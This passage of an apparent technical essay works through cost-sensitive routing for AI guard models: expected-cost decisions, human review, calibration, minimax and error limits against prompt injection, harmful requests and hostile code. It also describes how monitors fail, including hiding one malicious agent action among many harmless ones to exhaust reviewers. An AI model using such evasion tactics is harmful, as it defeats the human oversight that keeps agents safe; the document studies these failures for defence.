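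It is also hard in practice to put a cost on a rare catastrophe. Suppose one in a million messages that look ordinary leads to one. If the catastrophe costs a million points, it adds 1 point to the cost of allowing an ordinary message, which is still less than the 4 points for refusing a benign one. If it costs ten million, it adds 10 points, and the assistant should refuse everyone. Nobody can say which figure is right, yet the choice between them would matter more than every other number in the table.

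The usual reply is that a company with a fixed routing rule has already made the trade-off. Suppose its router has only two options and refuses a biology question whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If the company is indifferent between answering and refusing at exactly 1%, it considers a 1% chance of the harm as bad as a 99% chance of a wrongful refusal, so it treats the harm as 99 times worse. The rule implies this ratio whether or not the company writes it down, and writing it down lets other people argue with it. Giving catastrophes absolute priority doesn't avoid the trade-off either. No message has exactly zero chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a company that followed such a rule strictly would have to refuse every message.

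Lee and colleagues use this reasoning to set their costs. They suggest deciding first which attacks to ignore. If probes do 2 points of damage and the organisation chooses not to respond to them, then the response cost must be more than 2, say 20, and the other response costs can be set in proportion.

I think this reply defeats the view that a company can avoid comparing harms at all, but it proves less than it seems to.

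A rule often gives only a limit on a cost. Ignoring probes is consistent with a response cost of 3 or 3,000, so the rule doesn't determine the choice of 20.

A company's rules may also contradict each other. For example, it might consider biology and cyber harms equally bad, but refuse biology questions above a 1% chance of harm and cyber questions only above 30%. Those thresholds imply that a biology harm is 99 times worse than a wrongful refusal and a cyber harm only 2.3 times worse, so no single cost table can produce both rules. Calculating the implied costs reveals the contradiction, but not which rule to change.

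Some rules set no fixed exchange rate between harmful answers and refusals of benign questions. A company might decide to allow no more than one expected seriously harmful biology answer per year, and refuse as few benign questions as it can within that limit. If the number of attackers doubles, the company has to refuse more doubtful questions to stay under the cap, so the implied cost of a harmful answer rises even though nobody's view of the harm has changed.

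A weight inferred from a rule only describes what the company does. It could come from habit, legal advice or a rushed launch, and it could be wrong. Some decisions don't need a weight for each error. Anthropic needed only a rough ranking of the harms to launch Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. Narrowing the classifier later required finer comparisons, because unblocking each kind of question brought some benefit and some risk.

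Lee and colleagues add up the costs of attacks and responses in one total and computing costs in another, and compare systems on each total instead of converting everything to a single unit. An AI company could do something similar by using points for ordinary harms, where experts can argue about whether a refusal costs 10 or 15, and setting a separate limit for catastrophic ones. Experts may still disagree about the ordinary harms, as Wang and Tang (2012) point out in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*. If they do, it is more honest for the company to give a range than a single number.

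## Choosing a response when the category is uncertain

The router needs the true category to look up the right row of the cost table, but a guard can supply at most a probability for each category. The standard rule in decision theory is to calculate the average cost of each response, weighted by these probabilities, and choose the response with the lowest average.

### The expected-cost rule

For an input x, the expected cost of response a is

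Σₖ p(k|x) × C(k,a)

and the router chooses the response with the smallest sum. Here k stands for a true category, including benign, and the sum runs over all of them. The term p(k|x) is the probability that k is the true category of input x, and these probabilities add up to 1. C(k,a) is the cell of the cost table in row k and column a.

Ferrer explains that a router can't do better with the same probabilities, because the average cost over all traffic is the average of these sums across inputs. Choosing the smallest sum for each input therefore gives the smallest average.

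A simpler router picks the most probable category and looks up the response that suits it. This is the best policy for every input only if all errors cost the same, ignoring any constant added to the cost of every response for a given true category, since that changes no decision. Suppose there is one response per category, the right one costs 0 and any wrong one costs 1. The expected cost of the response for category k is then 1 − p(k|x), the total probability of the other categories, which is smallest for the most probable category. Elkan gives an example where errors have unequal costs and a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

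The simpler router also never chooses human review, because review isn't the best response to any single category.

### A worked example

Suppose the guard gives the worker's conversation a 10% chance of being benign, 30% of being a harmful request, 45% of containing an injected instruction and 15% of containing hostile code. Each cell below is one of these probabilities multiplied by the matching cost from the invented table.

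| Response | Benign (0.10) | Harmful request (0.30) | Injected instruction (0.45) | Hostile code (0.15) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 12 | 27 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| Refuse | 0.4 | 0 | 6.75 | 1.5 | 8.65 |
| Lock tools | 0.2 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Sandbox | 0.1 | 10.5 | 11.25 | 0 | 21.85 |
| Human review | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Human review has the lowest expected loss. Refusing also has a lower expected loss than locking the tools, even though the most likely category is an injected instruction, for which locking the tools is the right response. The 30% chance of a harmful request accounts for 9 of the 12.2 points of expected loss from locking the tools. Refusing is the wrong response to an injection, but the resulting loss is not very large.

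The supplier's page does contain an injection, so refusing loses 15 points here, while locking the tools would have lost none. But the router can't distinguish this conversation from others with the same probabilities. Across 100 such conversations, refusing would lose an expected total of 865 points, and locking the tools 1,220.

The best response changes as the guard assigns a higher probability to injection, even though the most likely category stays the same between 45% and 66%. If benign stays at 10% and hostile code at 15%, and probability moves from harmful request to injection, locking the tools has a lower expected loss than refusing once injection reaches about 53%, and a lower expected loss than human review once it reaches 66%.

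### The price of a review

Human review costs 5.9 points only if a reviewer is free. If the queue is full, each new case delays the others, and the router should add that delay to the cost of the review. Refusing costs 8.65 points, so it is better once the delay adds more than 2.75 points, or about 14 minutes of a worker's time.

Researchers in pattern recognition have long studied when a classifier should abstain, which here means passing the case to a person. The classic source is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which every wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs a smaller fixed amount. The classifier should therefore abstain whenever the chance that its best label is wrong exceeds that amount. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the rule for any cost table, which is to abstain when the lowest expected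 cost among the ordinary responses is higher than the cost of abstaining. For the worker's conversation, the lowest expected cost is 8.65 and abstaining costs 5.9, so the case goes to a reviewer. The expected-cost rule gives the same answer because review is another column in the table, and it also allows the cost of a review to depend on the true category.

A company may know how many cases its reviewers can handle but not what an extra case costs. If it knew the cost, the best policy would be to review cases whose expected cost is above a threshold and choose at random for those exactly at it. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy has the same form if the company instead caps the share of cases that go to review, or sets a target for the average cost of the rest, so a cap on reviews implies a price per review.

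Using the invented table, the company could calculate how much a review would reduce the expected loss in each case, compared with the best other response. If its reviewers can handle 200 cases a day, it should send them the 200 with the largest reductions. The smallest of those reductions is roughly the minimum that justifies a review. Under this table, a review never reduces the expected loss by more than about 5.8 points. The reduction is that large when an input is about 54% likely to contain hostile code, 43% an injection and 3% a harmful request, because refusing, locking the tools and sandboxing then each have an expected loss of nearly 12 points. If a queue adds more than 5.8 points to the loss from a review, no input is worth reviewing.

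The company also has to set the penalty for sending a case to review before it has seen the whole day's cases. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026) learns when to pass glaucoma cases to human experts, and its training includes a penalty for passing them on. After each round of training, the penalty rises if the system passed on more cases than its budget allows and falls if it passed on fewer. A company could adjust its review penalty the same way every hour, raising it during an attack and lowering it on a quiet night.

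*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a different approach as part of a design for preventing catastrophic misuse. The system compares the two responses with the lowest catastrophic risk and sends the case to internal review if the gap is small or the uncertainty is high. If no reviewer is authorised, it refuses and redirects the user. A small gap alone is a poor reason for a review. For example, if a conversation is 98% likely to be benign and 2% likely to contain an injection, allowing it costs 1.2 points and sandboxing it costs about 1.5. A review would cost about 5, far more than it could save.

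### Tired reviewers

More reviews can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied this with 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Each action could run automatically or go to a person. Running an action that should have been blocked carried a penalty of 50, while asking a person carried a penalty of 1, whether the action was safe or should have been blocked. If every action falls into one of those two groups, the guard should ask whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. Consistent with this, the policy with the lowest penalty for Turan's guard was to send almost everything to a person.

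That calculation assumes a reviewer who never tires. Turan then simulated one who catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each additional case until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, the safest policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

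An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from assumptions about the reviewer, as Turan acknowledges, so they don't establish how quickly real people tire. But the worker's case suggests that even a little tiredness matters. Allowing her conversation has an expected cost of 46.5, so if the reviewer approves an extra 6% of such cases without reading them, the expected cost of review rises by about 2.8 points. This is enough to make refusing the better choice, even with no queue.

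### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule uses the guard's probabilities without adjusting them, so they need to be calibrated. Of the inputs that the guard assigns a 30% chance of being harmful requests, about 30% should be harmful requests.

Guard models are often poorly calibrated. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested 18 of them on ten harm-detection benchmarks. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, ranged from 6% to 28% before any correction.

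Overconfidence can change the response even when the guard ranks the categories correctly. Suppose that, before calibration, the guard gave the worker's conversation an 82.5% chance of containing an injection, 16.3% of being a harmful request, 1.0% of containing hostile code and 0.2% of being benign. The expected loss then appears to be 5.1 points for locking the tools and 6.0 for a review, so the router locks the tools. If the calibrated probabilities are those in the worked example, the expected loss from locking the tools is actually 12.2 points, more than twice the router's estimate.

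*Jev thinks "I don't know'', but doesn't say it* (2026) contains a similar example from automation. The system acted as if a statement were true when it used the model's raw output, but as if it were false when it used the calibrated version of that output.

Bad calibration can also waste reviewers' time. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold above which a small guard would decide by itself, aiming for at least 80% of cases. On three other test sets, the version trained for calibration decided about three-quarters of cases, close to that target. The version without that training decided only about two-fifths, which would have left the rest to a person or a stronger model.

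### Testing and repairing calibration

To test calibration, the company needs reliably labelled inputs that were not used to train the guard. It groups these inputs by the probability the guard gave for a category (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and counts how many in each group belong to that category. It should test each category separately, because a guard could be right on average about how often inputs are harmful while overestimating the probability of injections and underestimating that of harmful requests. Both errors would push the router towards locking the tools.

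Checking predicted probabilities against actual outcomes is slow for rare categories. If only 25 inputs have a predicted probability of around 30%, the observed share that belongs to the category will typically be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone.

Ferrer recommends using the cost table to test the guard's calibration. The company first chooses responses using the guard's original probabilities and calculates the average cost on the test data. It then recalibrates the probabilities, chooses responses again and recalculates the average. The difference, called the calibration loss, is the average cost that poor calibration adds per input, in the same points as the table. The company should fit the recalibration on separate data, because fitting it on the test data can make the original probabilities look worse than they are.

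The cost that remains after the repair arises mostly because the guard cannot tell the categories apart, and only a better guard can reduce it. This remaining cost may well be larger than the part the repair removes. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies when a system can safely use a cheaper model, found that the share of cases the system can send to that model depends mainly on how well the router ranks them, not on calibration.

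The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw score for each category by one number, the temperature, before the classifier turns the scores into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the guard less confident. A temperature of 4 turns the overconfident figures above into the 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of the worked example.

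The company chooses the temperature that best fits the held-out data. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), using a single temperature reduced a guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Temperature scaling never changes which category is most likely, so it doesn't change the guard's accuracy. A company that judged it by accuracy would conclude that it had no effect, even though it changes the response in the worker's case.

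A single temperature can't correct a guard that overstates the probability of injections and understates that of harmful requests, because it makes the guard more or less confident about everything at once. The company needs a separate correction for each category. It could use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the guard's score to the observed frequency, or isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve but usually needs more data. It would then rescale the corrected probabilities to add up to 1. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tried both methods and temperature scaling, and the corrections brought calibration error below 2.5% in most cases. The paper's benchmarks test whether a guard detects harm, so the probabilities of individual categories may be harder to correct.

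The held-out data should also resemble the assistant's real traffic. About half of the conversations in GuardZoo are unsafe, while an office assistant's traffic is mostly harmless. If a guard was trained on data that was half harmful but only 10% of live traffic is harmful, an input that it rates as 50% likely to be harmful has a 10% chance of being harmful, provided nothing else differs.

A company without labelled examples has fewer ways to correct a guard model's confidence scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that most methods, including temperature scaling, need such examples, which may not exist for new kinds of input. The company can instead give the guard text with no content, such as "N/A", and correct for any bias towards one category, though this won't reveal whether the guard is overconfident about real attacks.

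The company can also adjust the thresholds instead of the probabilities. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayes, which tends to give extreme probabilities but ranks examples fairly well. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* applies the idea to abstaining. When the probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal. A separate threshold for each category does better, as the paper found with remote-sensing images. The company could tune these thresholds on held-out data, but would have to retune them whenever the costs changed.

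### Guards that return only a label

Many commercial guards return only either a yes-or-no answer or a single category, so the router can't calculate an expected cost for the individual input.

The router can still use an average. In the confusion matrix near the start, the invented guard labelled 36 inputs as prompt injection. Of these, 20 were injections, 6 were jailbreaks and 10 were benign. If jailbreaks count as harmful requests, the average cost for this label is 5.6 points for locking the tools, 5.7 for a review and 9.4 for refusing. The router should therefore lock the tools whenever it receives this label. That is a reasonable default, but it treats obvious and borderline injections alike. The router can't reserve reviews for borderline cases because the label doesn't identify them.

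Asking the same guard several times and counting its answers probably doesn't help much if the guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict. When Na had such a guard reason again about the same input, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, although the guard was wrong far more often than that. Its scores weren't much use either, since 99.8% of them were at 0 or 1. A company that wants probabilities may do better with a guard that produces a score without writing out its reasoning first.

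Another model can estimate when the guard is wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied this at Microsoft for services whose staff are not allowed to read customers' prompts. They tested three guards on 13 datasets, holding out each dataset when testing on it. The guards were right only 58% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten examples, judged whether each of the guard's decisions was correct. This improved accuracy by up to 25 percentage points compared with always trusting the guard.

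Faulkner and colleagues also ranked the guards' decisions by how likely they were to be correct. If they accepted an error rate of 15%, the best rankings let them keep between 37.5% and 52% of decisions and abstain on the rest. But calibration got worse on unfamiliar datasets, and results varied a lot between guards. The method only estimates whether a harmful-or-not decision is correct, so a router could use it to decide when to ask for a review, but not to choose between refusing and locking the tools.

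### Building the costs into training

So far, the guard has estimated probabilities without regard to costs, and the router has applied the costs afterwards. A company could instead train the guard to avoid high-cost errors.

The choice is easy with two categories, such as benign inputs and injections, and two responses, allowing the input or locking the tools. Locking the tools costs 2 for a benign input, and allowing an injection costs 60, so the router should lock the tools when the chance of an injection is above 2/62, or about 3.2%. An ordinary classifier chooses whichever category has a probability above 50%. Elkan proves a formula for moving that boundary by changing the training data. Applying it here means keeping one in 30 of the benign examples, or giving each of them a thirtieth of its usual weight. The classifier's 50% then corresponds to a true probability of about 3.2%.

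Elkan proves this but advises against relying on it. Changing the balance of the training data had little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, the standard methods of the time. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then using the classifier's probabilities and the costs to make each decision. Modern guards are neural networks, so this evidence may not apply to them, but the advice has other advantages.

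If a company trains the guard with reduced weights for benign examples and the router then applies the cost table, the costs are counted twice. The router would then lock the tools whenever the true chance of an injection was above about one in 900. A company that trains its guard this way has to recalibrate it before using the expected-cost rule.

With more than two categories, reweighting examples often can't represent the costs of misclassification. *Angle-Based Cost-Sensitive Multicategory Classification* (Yang, Guo and Chang, 2020) explains that in a two-category problem, a misclassified example can only have gone to the other category, so its weight can equal the cost of that error. With several categories, an injection could be misclassified as a harmful request or as hostile code, and a single weight can't reflect the different costs of those two errors.

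Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out when a single weight per category can still respect the costs. For any two categories, the ratio of their weights has to equal the ratio of the costs of confusing them in each direction. The weights exist only if all these ratios agree with each other. The harmful categories in the office assistant's table fail this test:

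- Treating a harmful request as an injection costs 30, and the reverse costs 15, so harmful requests need 2 times the weight of injections.
- Treating an injection as hostile code costs 25, and the reverse costs 20, so injections need 1.25 times the weight of hostile code.
- Treating a harmful request as hostile code costs 35, and the reverse costs 10, so harmful requests need 3.5 times the weight of hostile code.

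The first two ratios imply that harmful requests need 2.5 times the weight of hostile code, but the third ratio is 3.5, so no set of weights satisfies all three.

If sandboxing a harmful request cost 25 instead of 35, the ratios would agree, but the weights could still lead to the wrong response. Suppose an input had a 20% chance of being a harmful request, a 42% chance of containing an injection and a 38% chance of containing hostile code. Injection would have the highest weighted probability, so the router would lock the tools at an expected cost of 13.6, compared with 10.1 for refusing. Agreement between the ratios ensures the right choice when two categories are possible, but it isn't always enough with three. The calculation also leaves out human review.

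When the ratios disagree, Zhou and Liu split the problem into pairs of categories, train a reweighted classifier for each pair and combine the predictions by voting. They tried this with decision trees on 20 datasets. With cost tables that failed the test, it significantly reduced costs on 17 of the datasets compared with ignoring the costs, while the traditional way of reweighting did so on only 7. On one dataset with a very rare category, costs rose by 23%. The method needs six classifiers for four categories and would need 105 for GuardZoo's 15.

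Other training methods can use the whole table. Yang and colleagues replace the single weight with a training penalty that covers every wrong category an example could be assigned to and weights each one by its cost.

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, changes the training labels instead. It trains many copies of a classifier on random samples of the data and averages their probabilities for each training example. It then relabels each example with the label that has the lowest expected cost, and trains a final classifier on the new labels. If the company used responses as labels, a training example like the worker's conversation would get the label "human review" instead of "injected instruction". According to Waikato's *Metacost*, a documentation page for the machine-learning software Weka, MetaCost should give results similar to averaging many classifiers and applying the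 expected-cost rule, but it produces a single classifier, which runs faster.

That speed could make cost-based training worthwhile for a small guard on a phone if its cost table is stable and its set of responses is fixed. Cost-based training could also help a guard that is too small to learn every distinction, by focusing its training on the ones where mistakes matter most.

When costs change often, it is better to apply them after training. The cost of a review, for example, can change within an hour as the queue fills. With calibrated probabilities, the company only has to edit one column of the cost table, and the new rule applies from the next input. With any of the training methods, it would have to retrain the guard. *An Empirical Study of MAUC in Multi-class Problems with Uncertain Cost Matrices* (2012) makes the same point about two-category classifiers, which need only a new threshold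 when the costs change. Applying the costs after training also lets several products share a guard, each with its own cost table.

### Inputs with several harms

The rule so far assumes one true category per input, but a page that hides an order to run malware contains both an injection and hostile code. To handle such inputs, the company can replace the categories in the sum with sets of categories. The expected cost of response a becomes

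Σ_S p(S|x) × C(S,a)

where S is the full set of harms in the input. The empty set means benign. With the three harmful categories in the office assistant's table there are eight possible sets, so the table needs eight rows. With GuardZoo's 15 categories there are 32,768, and nobody could fill in a table of that size by hand.

Most of those sets will be rare, so the company could write rows for the common ones and use a formula for the rest. The formula could add the costs of the individual harms, but this can count the same loss twice. For example, the costs of refusing an injection and of refusing hostile code both include the worker's price comparison, which she can only lose once. Taking the larger cost avoids this but underestimates the damage if the injection steals her mail and the code steals her passwords. The company could reasonably take the larger cost for refusing and add the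 costs for allowing, where the harms are more likely to be separate.

The guard also has to supply a probability for each set of categories, but many guards give only a separate probability for each category, which doesn't show how often harms occur together. Suppose the guard gives an input a 60% chance of containing an injection, a 60% chance of containing hostile code, and no chance of containing a harmful request. The two harms could occur together in as few as 20% of such inputs or as many as 60%. The table shows the expected costs in each case, using the larger cost when both harms are present.

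| Response | Both harms in 20%, one harm in 80% | Both harms in 60%, benign in 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Lock tools | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Sandbox | 15.0 | 15.4 |

If no reviewer is available, locking the tools is best in one case and refusing is best in the other, even though the guard reports the same two probabilities in both. The company can use labelled data to estimate how often the harms occur together. Assuming they are independent would often be wrong, because an attacker who plants hostile code on a page may well add an instruction to run it.

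An input with more than one harm may also need a combined response. For a page with both an injection and hostile code, this could mean removing the assistant's access to the mailbox and running the script in a sandbox. The combined response gets its own column in the cost table. It would cost slightly more than either measure alone if the input is benign, but much less if both harms are present.

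Kachuee and colleagues always apply the most restrictive response, so they don't need costs, probabilities or another model to weigh the verdicts. But the most restrictive response can have a higher expected cost than a milder one. Suppose a detector for harmful requests and a detector for injections both flag a conversation, and in nine out of ten such cases the only real harm is the injection, while in the tenth it is the user's request. Refusing, the most restrictive response, would have an expected cost of 13.5 points, compared with 3 for locking the tools.

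## Deciding when costs or attack patterns are unknown

The expected-cost rule assumes the company knows its costs and probabilities. But experts often disagree about a cost, and attackers may change what they send after the company calibrates its guard.

### Break-even points for disputed costs

One of the most doubtful numbers in the office assistant's table is the 30 points for locking the tools when the user has made a harmful request. It depends on a guess that text alone is enough for three in four such users. Call this cost c. With the probabilities already used for the worker's conversation, locking the tools has an expected cost of

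3.2 + 0.30c

where the 3.2 comes from the benign and hostile-code rows. Refusing costs 8.65 whatever c is. Locking the tools is therefore better only if 3.2 + 0.30c is less than 8.65, which means that c must be below about 18.2. (Human review, at 5.9, beats both unless c is below 9, so the comparisons here assume that no reviewer is free.)

The break-even cost of 18.2 is about 45% of the 40 points for allowing the request outright. If one expert thinks text alone is enough for 60% of malicious users and another thinks 90%, their values for c are 24 and 36. Both values are above 18.2, so both experts should refuse. They only need to agree on whether c is above or below the break-even point.

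Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends this kind of analysis for government regulations whose benefits are hard to price. For example, the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the benefits it could price fell short of the costs by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. It had not priced benefits such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. It is useful to ask whether such benefits are worth more than the shortfall. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds on their value, or for similar harms that already have an accepted value. If neither exists, the agency should state what would have to be true for its decision to be right.

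Farber (2014) agrees in his reply, *Breaking Bad?*, that bounds are easier to judge than exact figures, but doubts that people who can't estimate a risk will reliably know its limits. He also warns about small chances of very large harms. Suppose the experts think c is 90% likely to be 15 and 10% likely to be 100. Then c is probably below the break-even point, but the company should compare the average of c with that point, not its most likely value. The average is 23.5, so the assistant should still refuse.

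The break-even point also differs between inputs. If the guard gave the conversation a 15% chance of being a harmful request and a 60% chance of containing an injection, with everything else unchanged, the break-even point would be about 51. That is more than the cost of allowing the request, so locking the tools would be better under any plausible value of c. Before the experts spend time debating c, the company could count how many recent inputs have a break-even point within the disputed range.

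### Minimax choice over several cost tables

When the disputed range includes the break-even point, the company can use minimax. It writes a cost table for each expert, finds each response's highest expected cost across the tables, and chooses the response for which this maximum is lowest. If the probabilities are right and one of the tables contains the true costs, the expected cost of the chosen response can't exceed that maximum.

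Wang and Tang first discard any table whose costs are all equal to or below those in another table, since it can never produce the maximum. If the experts disagree about only one cell, only the table with the highest cost in that cell remains, so minimax uses the most pessimistic expert's estimate.

Minimax can be too cautious. Suppose nine experts set c at 10 and one sets it at 19. Locking the tools costs 6.2 points by the nine experts' estimate and 8.9 by the other's, while refusing costs 8.65 by either estimate. A system that follows minimax refuses, because 8.65 is lower than the worst case of 8.9. This avoids a possible extra cost of 0.25 points but gives up a saving of 2.45 points that nine of the ten experts expect.

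The choice is harder when one expert thinks some mistakes cost more, and others less, than another expert does. Suppose a security expert uses the original table, while a product manager thinks locking the tools on a harmful request costs only 10 and refusing an injection costs 25 instead of 15. In the table below, regret is a response's cost minus the lowest cost available under the same expert's table.

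| Response | Cost, security expert | Cost, product manager | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 8.65 | 13.15 | 13.15 | 6.95 |
| Lock tools | 12.2 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 3.55 |

Under minimax, the company locks the tools. Wang and Tang apply the method to total cost across all inputs, which allows a better compromise. Over 100 conversations like this one, locking the tools every time would cost up to 1,220 points and refusing every time up to 1,315. Locking the tools in 43 and refusing in 57 would cost at most about 1,018, whichever expert is right. Wang and Tang prove under mild assumptions that, for classifiers with two categories, the best compromise is either the best classifier for a single table or the best compromise between two of them, no matter how many experts there are.

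Minimax can also depend on numbers that shouldn't matter. If the security expert adds 10 points to the cost of every response to an injection, their own preferences stay the same. But their cost rises to 16.7 for locking the tools and 13.15 for refusing, so refusing becomes the minimax choice.

Minimax regret avoids this problem because such additions cancel out. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes it as a way to decide when a person's values are only roughly known, but one that is often too hard to compute. With five responses and a few tables, a spreadsheet is enough. Minimax regret selects locking the tools both in the example above and in the one with ten experts, where the highest regret is 0.25 for locking the tools and 2.45 for refusing. Like minimax, it doesn't account for how many experts hold each view.

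### Limits on error rates

Some companies will find it easier to say that the guard may put at most 5% of injections in the wrong category than to say what each error costs. Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification. With two categories, it keeps one error rate below a limit and makes the other as low as possible. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, extend it to any number of categories. The classifier should

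minimise Σₖ wₖRₖ, subject to Rₖ ≤ αₖ for each category that has a limit

Here Rₖ is the share of inputs from true category k that the classifier puts in any other category, wₖ is the weight the company gives to those errors, and αₖ is the limit.

Tian and Feng solve this by turning the limits back into costs. Their method gives each limited category a multiplier λₖ, which is zero or more, and assigns an input to the category with the highest value of

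p(k|x) × (wₖ + λₖ)/πₖ

where πₖ is how common category k is. (For a category without a limit, λₖ is zero.) The multiplier works as an extra cost for errors on that category. If the classifier would meet a limit anyway, its multiplier is zero, and tighter limits generally need larger ones. Like a fixed routing rule, the limits therefore imply relative costs.

This version treats all errors on a category alike, but for routing, it matters which wrong category an input receives. Tian and Feng also give a version with a separate limit for each pair of true and assigned categories. For instance, the company could allow the guard to label up to 10% of injections as harmful requests but only 2% of harmful requests as injections. The solution is then the expected-cost rule, with a cost table that the method calculates from the limits.

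Limiting how often severe cases end up in milder categories need not make a classifier much less accurate overall. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software that applies such limits to categories ranked by severity. In one example with two limits, an ordinary classifier broke the first in 82% of trials and the second in 98%. The software reduced these rates to 4.8% and 14.2%, while the overall error rate rose only from 22.3% to 22.7%.

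Sometimes no classifier can meet all the limits. Suppose a guard cannot tell 30% of harmful requests apart from 30% of injections, but classifies all the others correctly. If it labels all the ambiguous inputs as injections, it gets 30% of harmful requests wrong, and if it labels them all as harmful requests, it gets 30% of injections wrong. Any split gives two error rates that add up to 30%, so the guard can meet limits of 10% and 20% but not 10% and 10%. Tian and Feng's method detects this conflict because its multipliers keep growing. The multipliers also imply a minimum for the weighted error. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted error cannot exceed 1, so the method reports that the limits conflict when the implied minimum is above 1.

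The company then needs a better guard, looser limits or human review. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, study the last option for two categories. Their classifier uses two thresholds on a score, leaves the inputs between them undecided, and applies each error limit only to the inputs it decides. In the example above, sending 12.5% of each category to review, all of them lookalikes, would lower both error rates to 10% of the remaining inputs.

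### Checking that a limit holds

A guard that meets an error limit on test data may still exceed it in use, because the test result is partly luck. Rava and Gang simulated this with limits of 10% on both error rates and 500 calibration examples per category. With a method that only required the measured error rates to be below the limits, at least one true error rate exceeded its limit in about half to three-quarters of trials, depending on how much the categories overlapped. Rava and Gang's method requires a safety margin, and with it a true error rate exceeded its limit in at most 0.5% of trials.

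The margin increases the number of reviews. At one level of overlap between the categories, their method left 42% of inputs undecided, compared with 19% for a rule based on perfect knowledge of both. When the categories were easier to separate, their method left 1.7% undecided.

Conformal methods also set thresholds from held-out examples, with a correction for sample size. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses one to limit how many jailbreaks get through in multi-turn conversations. It needs attack examples but no benign ones to set the threshold. For a 90% target and 60 attack conversations, it chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least 55 of them in time. A guard that ended every conversation immediately would also meet the target, so the company has to measure false alarms separately.

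A guard that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead searches for guard instructions that, with high confidence, keep the rate of missed attacks below a set limit while letting through as many benign inputs as possible.

A single limit for all inputs can hide a serious problem in a rare category. In the invented confusion matrix, injections are 40 of 1,000 inputs, so a guard could mishandle ten of them, or 25%, and still meet an overall limit of 1%. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, make this argument about the fields in an agent's tool calls. An attacker who changes the recipient of a payment does more damage than one who changes the wording of an email. Fields that set a destination, such as a payment's recipient, were about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of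 1% could let attackers control about 8% of them.

Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each type of field, but this requires enough examples of each type. With n examples, the lowest limit their basic method can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. They had at most 22 examples of password-like fields for any one model, so they had to combine these with other risky types. The resulting guarantee covers the combined group, not passwords alone. A company would have the same problem with a rare harm category.

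Strict limits can also make an assistant much less useful. Without a defence, agents completed 35% of tasks in recorded runs of six models that are now old. Completion fell to 10% when the system rejected every tool call with a suspicious field, and to 25% when it could replace the suspicious value with a trusted one.

### When the mix of attacks changes

If injections become more common, a conversation with the same wording is more likely to contain one. Let wₖ be the new frequency of category k divided by its old frequency. The corrected probability is

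wₖ p(k|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x)

so the router multiplies each probability by its ratio and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) derives this correction. The original probabilities have to be calibrated first, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out.

Suppose injections become three times as common relative to the other categories. In the worker's conversation, the probabilities change as follows.

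| Category | Old probability | After multiplying | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Harmful request | 30% | 0.30 | 15.8% |
| Injected instruction | 45% | 1.35 | 71.1% |
| Hostile code | 15% | 0.15 | 7.9% |

Locking the tools now has an expected cost of about 6.4, compared with about 11.7 for refusing, so locking has become the better choice. It would become the better choice once injections were a little over 1.5 times as common as before. A router that kept the old probabilities would still refuse, at nearly twice the expected cost.

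The company also has to detect when the mix changes, and counting the guard's labels can mislead it. If injections tripled in the invented confusion matrix, from 40 to 120, the guard would label 76 inputs as injections, up from 36, and 104 as jailbreaks, up from 80. The company would underestimate the rise in injections and conclude that jailbreaks had risen too, when they hadn't. It can correct for this by using the guard's known error rates to work out which true mix would produce those labels. But the mix may change again before the company has finished counting. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the standard correction assumes a known change, not one that is unknown and still under way.

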